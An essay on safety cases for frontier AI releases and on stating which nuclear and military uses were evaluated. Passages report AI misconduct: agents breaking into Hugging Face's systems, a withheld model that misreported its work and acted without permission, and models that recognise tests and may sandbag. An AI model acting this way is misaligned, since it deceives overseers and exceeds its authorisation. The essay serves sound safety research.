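# Safety cases for releasing frontier AI models: stating which military and nuclear-relevant uses were evaluated and which were not

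## What a safety case is and what a release decides

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most capable systems of its day. The company that trains one must decide whether people outside the company can use it, and on what terms. Before deciding, it usually explains in writing why it considers the risk acceptable. These documents are release assessments, meaning that the company bases its release decision on them. They go by several names (system card, risk report, model report).

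Most uses of a frontier AI model carry modest stakes, but a few, such as help with a nuclear weapons programme or military operations, carry high ones. A developer may test for some of these uses and not others, perhaps because it lacks specialists or the clearance to handle secret material. A reader who finds no warning about a particular use cannot tell whether the developer tested it and found little risk or never tested it. Safety cases, which engineers developed for other dangerous technologies, offer some protection against this confusion because whoever writes one must commit to a claim about one system in one setting.

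*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, defines a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, for the claim that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The definition comes from a 2007 document by the UK Ministry of Defence, which requires safety cases for all the equipment it acquires. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses nearly the same wording but adds that the argument must be defensible, meaning that someone other than the author should be able to challenge it. Usually, the developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a decision-maker such as a board or a regulator receives the result.

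### From design rules to arguments

Safety cases developed in energy, petrochemicals and transport. Companies in those industries used to assure safety by following specific design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules gave companies no reason to assess the safety of their systems as a whole. Safety cases made companies responsible for that assessment. In nuclear power, at petrochemical installations and on some railways, a regulator must now approve a safety case before it grants a licence to build or operate. Aerospace firms and makers of autonomous vehicles also write them to inform their own decisions. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that the method works, though most practitioners think it does, and some critics argue that it creates false assurance.

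A safety case has to end in a claim about outcomes, namely that the system does not pose unacceptable risk. A list of test results does not establish this by itself. If a developer reports that its model answered 31 per cent of the questions on a hard examination in reactor physics, nothing follows about safety until someone argues that the examination measures the knowledge a weapons programme would need, and that 31 per cent is low enough. A statement that the developer tested the model with the best methods available is not enough either, because it describes the process and could be true of a dangerous model.

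It also starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe until there is a convincing argument that it is safe. If a test is missing, the developer therefore has to either supply the evidence or stop claiming that the system is safe for the use in question.

### The four components

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and they sketch each part for an imaginary model. The sketch is meant to show the form of a safety case, and they do not claim that a case like it would be sound.

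The objectives state what "safe enough" means. In the sketch, a risk is unacceptable if the model has at least a one-in-ten-million (10⁻⁷) chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. Nobody could observe a rate that low by testing, so developers have to show that the risk is below it by reasoning from smaller claims that people can check.

The arguments consist of those smaller claims, arranged in a hierarchy. If all the claims are true, the model meets the objectives. The developer should also explain how confident it is in each claim and in the conclusion.

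Evidence means the results and an account of how the developer obtained them. The sketch lists a risk identification report, a record of which experts helped set the capability limits and how, an evaluation report that includes the test code, a report from external red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its faults), and a forecast of how later improvements might change what the model can do.

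The scope of a safety case sets the conditions under which its argument holds. It covers the model, who has access to it, which safeguards are running and how long the claim is valid. The imaginary model is open to anyone with a free online account, through an interface that its developer controls, while an AI monitor flags suspected violations to staff. The case allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and from scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps. It also allows for additional training, measured against a tenth of the original training computation. Once the model exceeds these allowances, the developer must write a new case. Without such expiry conditions, a reader cannot tell when an old safety claim has lapsed.

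### Two ways to argue that a model is safe enough

The simpler argument, called the inability argument, is that the model is safe because it could not do the dangerous thing well enough even if it tried. It relies on red lines, which are levels of capability that the model must not cross. One example is the claim that a model could not give serious help to a small group trying to make weapons-usable nuclear material. The kinds of evidence in Buhl and colleagues' sketch apply to that claim as follows.

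| Sub-claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The developer has found the steps at which a model's help would count | Risk identification report, checked by outside specialists |
| A model below the red line could not give serious help | Record of the expert consultation: names, method, result |
| This model is below the red line | Evaluation report with test code; report from external red-teamers |
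| It will stay below for the period of the claim | Forecast of what later improvements could add |

All four have to be true. If a developer is 95 per cent sure of each, its confidence that all are true is between 80 and 95 per cent, depending on how much the possible errors overlap. Even a thorough evaluation report addresses only the third line. The second is the easiest to leave out, because a threshold in a company's own policy can seem to need no defence.

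The argument also covers only the risks for which someone has set a threshold. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) set thresholds for biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It listed "Nuclear and Radiological" as a research category, meaning that OpenAI was still developing threat models and advanced evaluations for it. A model could therefore stay below every threshold in that framework without having been tested for nuclear capabilities. The categories may have changed since then, because OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

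Once a model crosses a red line, its developer needs the safeguards argument that filters, access limits or monitoring will prevent misuse even though the model has the capability. For example, if a model can write working attacks on a power station's control systems, the developer might argue that release is still acceptable because a filter blocks such requests and staff review suspicious accounts. For this argument to hold, the filter must recognise a request even when a user disguises it or spreads it over many messages, so skilled attackers need to test the filter. Staff must act before the harm is done, so the developer needs figures on how many cases the monitor catches and how quickly people respond. It must also be impossible to run the model without the filter, which depends on the security of the model's parameters and on the form of release. A safeguards argument made for one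 form of access can therefore fail under another.

Under OpenAI's policy, the switch from one argument to the other comes when a model reaches the level the company calls High. Such a model must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk before deployment. At the level above, Critical, the company also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI has to argue that the safeguards are sufficient, because no test result alone settles that.

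Buhl and colleagues mention a third possible argument for very capable systems, that the model will not use its capabilities to cause catastrophic harm. This argument concerns the model's own conduct, while the other two concern what people could do with the model. Model conduct became the pressing issue at OpenAI in 2026.

### What developers publish

A company's safety framework is its general policy for all its frontier models, and release assessments are made under that policy. A safety case concerns a single system. It must confirm that the company followed its policy and also justify the policy, by explaining why a model below the thresholds is safe enough to release in the chosen way.

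System cards are the most familiar release assessments. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) accompanied the company's flagship model in September. It has chapters on refusals, jailbreaks (prompts that talk a model out of its restrictions), health, hallucinations, alignment (whether the model acts as people intend) and monitorability (how reliably an overseer can detect misbehaviour). A chapter headed "Preparedness" starts on page 71 with assessments of capability. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, contributed tests of alignment. The card contains a great deal of evidence, but most of its chapters are organised by type of test. A safety case would be organised by claim, so that a reader could start from "safe enough for these users" and trace the support for it. Readers of a system card must make many of those connections themselves,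 and can more easily miss a claim that has no evidence.

A risk report, as Anthropic calls it, is closer in form to a safety case. It is already an argument, because it starts from a way harm could occur and uses the model's capabilities and safeguards to estimate the risk. Whether it amounts to a safety case depends on how precisely the author states the scope and the level of risk that would have been too high.

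The third kind exists because of law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company handles models that fall under California's frontier AI statute or that the EU's AI Act classes as "general-purpose models with systemic risk". Under the EU rules, OpenAI prepares Safety and Security Model Reports. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, a secondary account, the company must consider at least every six months whether the reports for its most capable models need updating, and must revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. If Blockport is right, the reports link the safety claim to the present state of the model, which a one-off system card may not do. But updating the reports does not by itself supply the safety argument, because a company could revise its figures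 twice a year and never explain why they are good enough.

### What there is to decide

"Release" covers several decisions about who can use a model, and the wider the access, the less the developer can do to undo a mistake. The developer can withhold the model altogether, let only its own employees use it, or admit a small group of outsiders whose identity and purpose it has checked. A wider option is hosted access, where anyone with an account can send requests to a model that stays on computers controlled by the developer or its partner. The widest is open-weight release, where the developer publishes the model's parameters and anyone can copy, run and alter the model.

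Each step changes the scope, and a safety case for one step does not carry over to the next. Evidence that vetted researchers have not misused a model is weak support for releasing it to the public. Internal use also needs its own argument, because employees may connect a model to code and systems that ordinary customers never use. OpenAI's governance framework covers internal deployment only in some cases, for risks from models circumventing oversight.

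Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, the leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The author, reviewer and decision-maker therefore all belong to the same organisation. Buhl and colleagues allow this arrangement for self-regulation, but it is weaker than the outside approval a nuclear operator must obtain.

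### OpenAI's practice in the autumn of 2026

OpenAI began to use the term "safety case" for its own work after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. In mid-September its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company now prepared explicit safety cases before certain training runs that it expected to raise a model's capabilities significantly, as Business Today reported in *No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness*. OpenAI's post of 28 September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, was more modest. The company wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required" before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but the company called that an "aspirational north star"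 and doubted that such cases could soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The two statements are compatible if Altman used the term loosely for documents that the post ranked below a safety case.

OpenAI's September guidelines address the risk that a model might misbehave or escape during training, including how to contain and monitor it and when to halt the run. OpenAI says they cover neither internal nor external deployment, according to The Indian Express in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. But release decisions could borrow one of their rules. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior people, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review each case, and any of them should be able to veto the run.

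By its own account, OpenAI had put this aspiration into practice by 18 November. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company has "introduced new processes such as safety cases" and now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. The post divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a model must pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next. A safety case about release would fit naturally in the review before external deployment. But the sentence that mentions safety cases ties them most closely to training, and it isn't clearly a promise to produce one for each new product.

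On the day of the September post, OpenAI also confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", as The Business Times reported in *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*. ("Scope" here means the limits a user sets on a task, not the scope of a safety claim.) According to the Wall Street Journal, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further and use it for later versions.

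A developer needs every sub-claim to hold before releasing a model, so one failure is enough to justify withholding it, and the developer need not write the rest of the argument. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's conduct, and the reasons it gave do not mention nuclear or military uses. An outsider therefore cannot infer from the decision how the model would have performed in either, or whether anyone had tested it for them.

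## Stating which uses were evaluated and which were not

A safety claim has to name uses that are narrow enough for someone to test. "Assessed for nuclear risks" is too broad, because it could refer to helping a small group build a crude weapon or to helping a state's physicists write faster simulation code. The two need different things from a model, so testing how much it helps the small group doesn't show how much it would help the state.

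### How to describe a use

A testable description of a use covers who acts, with what skill and resources, on what task, with which model version, tools and safeguards, and towards what harm. Uplift is a comparison, so the description also needs a baseline, which is the help these people could have had without the model.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how the maker of the Claude models manages catastrophic risks, gives a description nearly as full. One of its thresholds concerns AI that could replace the scarce experts a team now needs to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic describes the team as a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of top universities. The harm is an event at least as bad as COVID-19, and the baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

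None of the policy's thresholds covers nuclear weapons, but a similar description for them might involve four engineers with two million dollars and no experience handling nuclear material who try to design a small uranium enrichment plant. They use version 3.0 of a model for six weeks through its public website, where it can search the web and run code, with the developer's filter on. The harm would be enough weapons-usable uranium for one bomb. The baseline is the same four people with the internet and a 2023 model.

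Testers could approximate this scenario, and a reader could tell when a real case falls outside it. If a national laboratory replaces the engineers, the evidence no longer covers the case, because experts may need little explanation but a lot of code. If the model gains access to specialised simulation software, it may succeed at tasks it failed in the test. If someone switches the filter off, any result that depended on it no longer holds. The developer may still argue that the old evidence carries over, but it has to do so in the document.

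Developers change single elements like these in practice. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it kept the safeguards of an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, except that it now let users at every access level search source code for vulnerabilities. It still blocked the same search in compiled programs, which attackers more often need. Attempts to break Fable 5's filter remain useful evidence about the requests that both models block, but not about what people might do with the flaws that Opus 5 finds for them in source code.

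The setting of an evaluation also matters. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that it considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and that it relies on different protections once people use a model for practical work. A model's good record in training without internet access is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave with a browser.

### Four labels

Once a developer has listed the uses that could cause severe harm, it can give each of them one of four labels.

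"Evaluated by the developer" means that the document gives the developer's test evidence and the test conditions. A use can have this label even if the developer found it dangerous. The developer should say whether it tested what the model can do, how well the safeguards work, or both.

The label "Evaluated by another body, results withheld" suits nuclear tests that a developer runs with the US government when the findings are secret. The developer can still name the body, the model version and the date, and say whether the body reached a verdict. Readers then know whose judgement they are relying on, even though they cannot check it. If the developer cannot report a verdict, readers know little more than they would about an untested use.

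Some existing practices show how a developer could mark what it withholds. Anthropic has committed to disclosing each redaction in its public risk reports and aims to give a brief reason, such as national security restrictions. Apollo Research, the evaluator that contributed to OpenAI's Astra card, has agreed to more detailed terms for a study of whether OpenAI's models might covertly work against the company. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will publish the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but Apollo can explain how the removal affects a reader's ability to judge its conclusions. A government laboratory could add a similar note to a nuclear verdict without revealing any test questions.

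"Excluded by policy but untested" means the developer forbids the use and has no evidence about it. If the developer has tested a forbidden use, the right label is "evaluated", and the ban is an additional fact.

"Unexamined" means there is no evidence either way, so the developer makes no safety claim. The label covers both uses the developer considered and set aside and uses nobody thought of. Identifying the uses the developer set aside is useful because readers can then ask why.

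### Why a ban is not evidence

A developer that bans a use in its usage policy tells users what it wants and gains grounds to close accounts. The ban does not show whether the model could carry out the task or how many people would obey. A safety case for a dangerous capability is mostly about people who intend serious harm, who are the least likely to be put off by a company's terms.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives an example of this reasoning. Anthropic's terms of service already forbade customers to use Claude to develop competing models, but the company also added classifiers, which are automated filters that detect certain kinds of request, to block work on frontier AI development. It did so to avoid speeding up "the actors most willing to violate these terms". A rule against designing weapons likewise needs enforcement to avoid helping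 the actors most willing to break it.

A ban becomes part of a safety argument once the developer enforces it with a safeguard and tests that safeguard, because the test provides the evidence. A developer can also lift a ban without changing the model, for instance by exempting a government customer. A use labelled "excluded" would then be unexamined, and the missing evidence would matter more because people would now be using the model that way with permission.

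### The labels applied to an invented model

Suppose a developer is about to offer the public hosted access to Tern 3.0, an invented model whose filters cover biology and cyberattacks. The list of uses might include these six rows.

| Use | Label | Basis | What the developer can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology graduates with no laboratory experience plan the production of a known pathogen over two days, with web search and no filter | Evaluated by the developer | Trial with 30 graduates using Tern and 30 using only the internet | Uplift was below a stated limit for this group, task and version |
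| A lone attacker with basic programming skills tries to disrupt a power station through the public website, with the filter on | Evaluated by the developer | Ten hired specialists spent 200 hours trying to get past the filter | The filter stopped a stated share of attempts on the hosted version |
| Four engineers with no nuclear experience design a small enrichment plant | Evaluated by another body, results withheld | A government laboratory tested version 3.0 and raised no objection | The laboratory's verdict, which readers cannot check |
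| A state weapons programme has its own physicists and uses Tern to speed up warhead simulations | Unexamined | None | Nothing |
| Army officers use Tern to choose targets from drone images | Excluded by policy but untested | A clause in the usage policy | The developer forbids this use |
| Army supply staff use Tern to plan deliveries of fuel and spare parts | Unexamined | None; the policy allows the use | Nothing |

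"Assessed for nuclear risk" would be an inaccurate summary of the table's two nuclear rows, because the government laboratory evaluated only use by amateurs, and its verdict does not extend to a state with physicists. The military rows have different labels but the same amount of evidence. An army that adopted Tern for supply planning because the policy allowed it would be relying on a permission that no test supports.

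The version number belongs in the description because, if the developer replaced Tern 3.0 with 3.1, it would have to argue that each result still held or move that result's row to "unexamined".

### The June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic published the card on 9 June 2026, but access to both models stopped three days later after a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. The card covers one set of weights (the numbers a model learns in training) in two configurations. Fable 5 was for general use and had extra safeguards that blocked high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic lifted the relevant safeguards for Mythos 5 and gave it only to a few vetted partners.

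Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share weights, a capability test of Mythos 5 is also evidence about what Fable 5 could do if someone broke through its filters. Evidence about the filters applies only to Fable 5. Anthropic states which configuration each evaluation used, so readers can tell the two kinds of evidence apart. In its launch post, Anthropic also inferred that Fable 5 would behave about as well as Mythos 5 because the underlying model was the same. This is reasonable for the model's own conduct, but someone labeling each use as evaluated or not would record it as an inference.

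Fable 5's filters also make it harder to tell which model a test covers. In Anthropic's apps, the filters sent requests they detected as sensitive to "the most recent Claude Opus model", which was Opus 4.8 at the time. In the programming interface, they blocked such requests by default, but outside developers could choose to send them to another model. Anthropic gave this handling as the reason Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. The card's wording implies that a newer Opus would take over these requests even if Fable 5 didn't change, and the comparison with Opus 4.8 would then no longer describe what users got.

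Chemical and biological weapons clearly count as evaluated. A model passes Anthropic's CB-1 threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and use, known kinds of weapon that could do catastrophic damage. On a test of virology questions with images, Mythos 5 scored 0.56, while human experts averaged 0.221. On two long virology tasks it scored 0.77 and 0.91, and Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be fully confident whether the model had passed the threshold and treated it as if it had, so it relies on the safeguards argument for CB-1.

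The other threshold, CB-2, covers new weapons that would otherwise require a world-leading specialist. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross it, but called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. In one exercise, six pairs, each with a biologist and an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were generalists. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all the specialist pairs on scientific quality and feasibility, and graders estimated that such plans would normally take 40 to 95 working days. But Anthropic also found that the model rarely produced new ideas and often carried out plans even after detecting flaws in them.

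Describing the CB-2 use simply as "evaluated" would hide gaps in the evidence. The threshold concerns a programme with millions of dollars, while the exercises used small teams for short periods. The crop exercise was a harmless stand-in for weapons work. Anthropic could not check in a laboratory whether the biological designs would work. For the expert panels, the uplift trials and the automated CB-1 tests, it used an earlier snapshot of the model that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. It expected the final version to have broadly similar capabilities but did not compare the two directly.

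A fair entry for CB-2 would therefore read "evaluated by the developer, threshold judged not crossed, low confidence". Anthropic also added classifiers to Fable 5 that restricted frontier biology research, so the release did not rest on that judgement alone. It acknowledged that a very capable state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching the unprotected model, for example by stealing the weights. The classifiers therefore offer little protection against states.

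Nuclear uses are much harder to label as evaluated or not evaluated. The card's table of contents has no heading that names nuclear or radiological weapons, and its sections on weapons cover chemistry and biology. A general section such as "Harmful request evaluations" could still include a nuclear question, but testing whether the model refuses it would provide evidence about a safeguard and would not show how much the model knows. A reader has to search more than 300 pages to find out whether the card contains any nuclear evidence, but could find the answer in one line of a list of labelled uses.

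The card's treatment of weapons research in general could mislead a quick reader. One of its threat models covers AI that automates or dramatically accelerates the work of large research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, "weapons development" and AI itself. Anthropic determined that this threat model was "not applicable" to Mythos 5 for two reasons, both about AI research: the model could not replace the company's own researchers, and it had not doubled the speed of AI progress. Anthropic explains in its policy that its evaluations focus on AI research "for now" because current systems are probably strong there and the field is easier to assess.

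This could support an argument that a model which cannot automate the research it is best at cannot automate weapons research either, but a model can be dangerous well before it can fully automate a research team. The crop exercise suggested that the same model could make up for missing specialist knowledge in one field, even though it was not close to replacing AI researchers. So Anthropic's evidence for this threat model leaves weapons development outside chemistry and biology unexamined.

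All these labels apply to the June version. In September, Anthropic published a card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which match or exceed Mythos 5 across its cyber tests. Citing the June card for the newer models goes beyond its scope.

### Risk categories in the developers' policies

What a developer tests depends heavily on the categories in its safety framework. Anthropic's current policy (version 3.4, in force since July 2026) and the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework divide the risks as follows.

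| Risk | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds | Tracked category |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No threshold | Research category |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | Tracked category |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Threshold | Tracked category |
| AI that acts against its overseers | Threshold | Research categories |

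On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical cyber threshold. OpenAI was rewriting its framework at the time, but the announcement still linked to the April 2025 version.

Both companies once gave nuclear risks more prominence. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats as a single category. When OpenAI revised it in April 2025, thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the company was downgrading or excluding key risk areas. Anthropic (2026) records on its policy's history page that in October 2024 it was designing safeguards with all four kinds of weapon in mind. In March 2025 it added a threshold, again for all four, for substantial help to state programmes with moderate resources. States are the main builders of nuclear weapons, so that threshold addressed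 the relevant actor more closely than anything in the July 2026 table. Anthropic's short summary of its February 2026 rewrite, on the same page, does not mention nuclear risks.

A missing category is still weak evidence that a developer did not test for that risk. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks either, but the June card has a whole chapter on them. Anthropic also keeps a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, as OpenAI does, so the policy alone cannot show that Anthropic has no nuclear category. The categories show which areas a developer has promised to examine, so a reader needs the release assessment to find out what it tested on a given model.

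OpenAI's criteria for choosing categories create a further problem. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability counts as risk-relevant only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Requiring measurability makes sense for setting a threshold, because a company cannot enforce a limit it cannot check. But using the same requirement to decide what to report would leave out the uses the company knows least about. Nuclear weapons work could fail the requirement just because the people who know how to test for such work may not discuss it. OpenAI partly avoids this by keeping its list of research categories. A release assessment could mark each item on that list "unexamined" until a test exists.

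### Does a general-purpose model have too many uses to list?

A developer's list of uses does not have to be complete if it comes with a default rule that any unlisted use counts as unexamined. No list could be complete, because people can use a general-purpose model for almost anything. With this rule, the developer only has to describe the uses for which it has evidence.

Drug labels already make a similar distinction between evaluated and unevaluated uses. In the United States, a manufacturer lists on the label the conditions for which the regulator has accepted evidence that the drug works. A doctor may lawfully prescribe it for something else, but cannot cite the approval as evidence that it will help. If nobody has done adequate trials in children, the label commonly states that safety and effectiveness in children "have not been established". A separate heading, contraindications,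 covers patients for whom the drug is known to be too dangerous. A release assessment likewise needs to distinguish uses that nobody tested from uses that testers found dangerous.

Makers of self-driving cars also specify an operational design domain, the conditions in which they designed the car to drive itself. It might consist of certain streets in one city, below a certain speed and without snow. Makers don't have to list every road on which the car might fail. A fully automated car should also be built to detect when it is about to leave its domain and stop safely.

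Neither comparison holds when users are hostile. Patients gain nothing by secretly taking a drug for an untested purpose, and cars don't face weather designed to fool them, but someone who wants help with a weapon has a strong reason to make the request look like ordinary engineering. Fable 5's classifiers resemble a car's check on its surroundings, since they detect certain topics and send the request elsewhere, but they have to work against people who are trying to fool them. If a developer publishes the weights, users can also run the model without the classifiers. A drug company can reasonably treat unlisted uses as outside its claim and leave the decision to doctors, but an AI developer can't dismiss a dangerous use as easily, because releasing the model may still make that use possible.

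The default rule is also not enough on its own, because it gives help with a birthday poem and help with a warhead the same label, which is too broad to inform a reader. A developer should therefore start from severe harms, work out who could use the model to cause them, and name those uses even where it has no evidence. Anthropic's policy requires each risk report to document the criteria the company used to choose its threat models. The report could include a sentence there on why nuclear weapons did or did not qualify, so that a specialist could challenge the choice.

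A developer could also object that the rule excludes useful inferences. If a model cannot solve undergraduate physics problems, nobody needs a separate test to doubt that it could design a warhead. The rule can allow this inference if the developer lists warhead design as a use and gives the physics result as indirect evidence. The developer would then have to justify concluding from the physics result that the model cannot design a warhead, which might be reasonable if the model fails nearly every question but not if it fails a third of them.

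Developers have a commercial reason to resist these disclosures. A company that lists ten unexamined uses looks more careless than a competitor that lists none, even if the competitor has tested less. The default rule removes much of the competitor's advantage if customers and regulators apply it to everyone, because they would treat any use the competitor didn't mention as unexamined too.

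## How much a test result can support

Suppose the developer of Tern 3.0, the invented model from the previous section, runs its own nuclear test in addition to the government laboratory's. The model correctly answers 12 of 60 questions on uranium enrichment. The developer decided in advance that a score below 50 per cent would mean the model could not give serious help to four engineers with no nuclear experience, so it now makes that claim.

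The score shows only that one version of the model, prompted in one way, answered 12 of these 60 questions. On other questions of the same kind, the model would probably get between 12 and 32 per cent right. To make a claim about the engineers designing a plant, the developer has to assume that the questions resemble that work, that its testers drew out the best the model could give, that the model did not hold back because it recognised a test, and that the test ran under the conditions the testers thought it did.

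Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe the usual procedure in *Declare and Justify* (2024). Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design tasks that stand in for the dangerous work, and try to get the model to do them. If it succeeds, the developer holds back the release or adds precautions. If it fails, the developer treats it as safe to deploy. Barnett and Thiergart argue that this last inference depends on assumptions that developers should state and defend, and that nobody can currently justify many of them. One assumption is that the evaluators have thought of every serious route to harm, and the others concern the tests themselves. A list of which uses were and were not evaluated at least lets readers challenge the first assumption.

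### Resemblance to the real task

A proxy task supports an inability argument only if a model that fails the proxy would also fail the real task. If Tern's questions are mostly about designing a component that the engineers could buy, its low score is weak evidence about whether they would succeed.

A test's difficulty also affects what its result can support. A model that fails a test much easier than the real work is probably too weak for that work, but failing a harder test doesn't show whether the model could do it. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to say which scores would "rule out" a capability and which would "rule in" one. In their worked example, science undergraduates average 60 per cent on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. A model that scores below 60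 almost certainly lacks expert skill, because the test is easier than helping in a real laboratory. A score above 60 is only minor evidence that the model has the skill, and the developer should test further.

The format of a test can also hide a difference between models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a virology test that OpenAI ran on its o3 model. Each question had one right answer to pick, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent, so a reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology. SecureBio, which designed the test, recommends a harder format in which the model must find every correct option. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent.

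Even a good test of knowledge may not predict how much a model helps people. Anthropic reported in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that the model outperformed Opus 4.5 on a suite of biology tests. In a trial with experts, however, it was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, and the experts' plans contained slightly more critical errors. Anthropic also said it had a limited understanding of who might build biological weapons and what capabilities they would need, partly because access to information is restricted. Without that understanding, a developer cannot be sure it is testing the right skills, even if it runs the test carefully.

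### Why a test sets no upper bound

A model that completes a task can do at least that much, but a failure shows only that these testers, with the tools and time they had, did not get it to succeed. Someone else might find a better prompt, supply better software, or let the model try more times. There is no principled way to tell whether testers have reached a model's best performance, so a failed test does not establish an upper limit on what the model can do.

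The gap between a model's test score and what it can do may be large. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on buffer overflows, a type of software flaw. The model exploited 5 per cent of the flaws in the original benchmark. When a later project, Naptime, gave it better scaffolding, it exploited 71 per cent on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. A developer that had published the first figure as evidence that the model could not exploit these flaws would have been wrong, even though the model itself had not changed. Opus 4.6 showed a smaller gain, more than doubling its score on one AI research task when Anthropic gave it an experimental scaffold. Further training after release can also add capability, which is a separate problem from elicitation during the test.

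Developers try to avoid underestimating their models. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Opus 4.6, including "helpful-only" versions without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and used the highest score any of them achieved. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, a review of that model's system card, OpenAI counts refusals as successes on some tests and calls the result a "conservative upper bound on performance". This removes one source of error, but the bound applies only to that test and set-up, so the model might be able to do more with better tools.

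A successful result can also mislead, though this problem is easier to fix. If the model saw the answers in training or found them online, its score does not show that it has the skill being tested. Anthropic warned that leaked answers might have inflated Opus 4.6's score of 99.79 per cent on a high-school mathematics competition.

Even if no test can set an upper bound on a model's capabilities, the inability argument can still work for misuse. As Barnett and Thiergart accept, testers in this case don't need to find the model's true limit. They need only be better than the attackers at getting dangerous help out of it. Professional testers with an unfiltered model, the ability to train it further and several months to work can probably outperform four amateurs using a public website. A developer should therefore limit the claim to attackers with less skill, time and access than the testers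 had.

This reasoning fails against a state weapons programme. The state may have better specialists than the developer, and its capabilities are secret, so the developer cannot show that its testers were stronger. The testers also lose their advantage if someone steals or publishes the weights, because attackers can then retrain the model just as the testers did.

STREAM's "rule out" scores are hard to reconcile with the claim that failed tests provide little evidence of inability, unless the developer leaves a margin for better elicitation. A near-total failure, like the physics example in the previous section, leaves such a margin, but a model that scores just under a threshold may need only a better scaffold to cross it. Given the fourteenfold improvement in the GPT-4 Turbo case, a developer would have to explain why its own result could not improve as much.

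The margin shrinks as models improve. Opus 4.6 roughly reached the scores below which Anthropic could easily rule out its next threshold for automated AI research. The company then relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed that the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher. This may have been the best evidence available, but it meant that the inability argument was based on judgement rather than measurement. Anthropic wrote that confident rule-outs were becoming "increasingly difficult" for biological weapons as well.

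### Models that recognise a test

Test results may not represent how a model behaves in ordinary use if the model can tell it is being tested. It might behave better than usual, which would undermine evidence about its conduct, or deliberately do worse on a dangerous task, which evaluators call sandbagging.

Evaluators can count how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test, but the model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often than Opus 4.5, but further analysis by Anthropic, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, suggested that it could often distinguish tests from real use without saying so. He agreed with Anthropic that this was not yet distorting the results much, but predicted that later models would recognise tests more often and mention it less.

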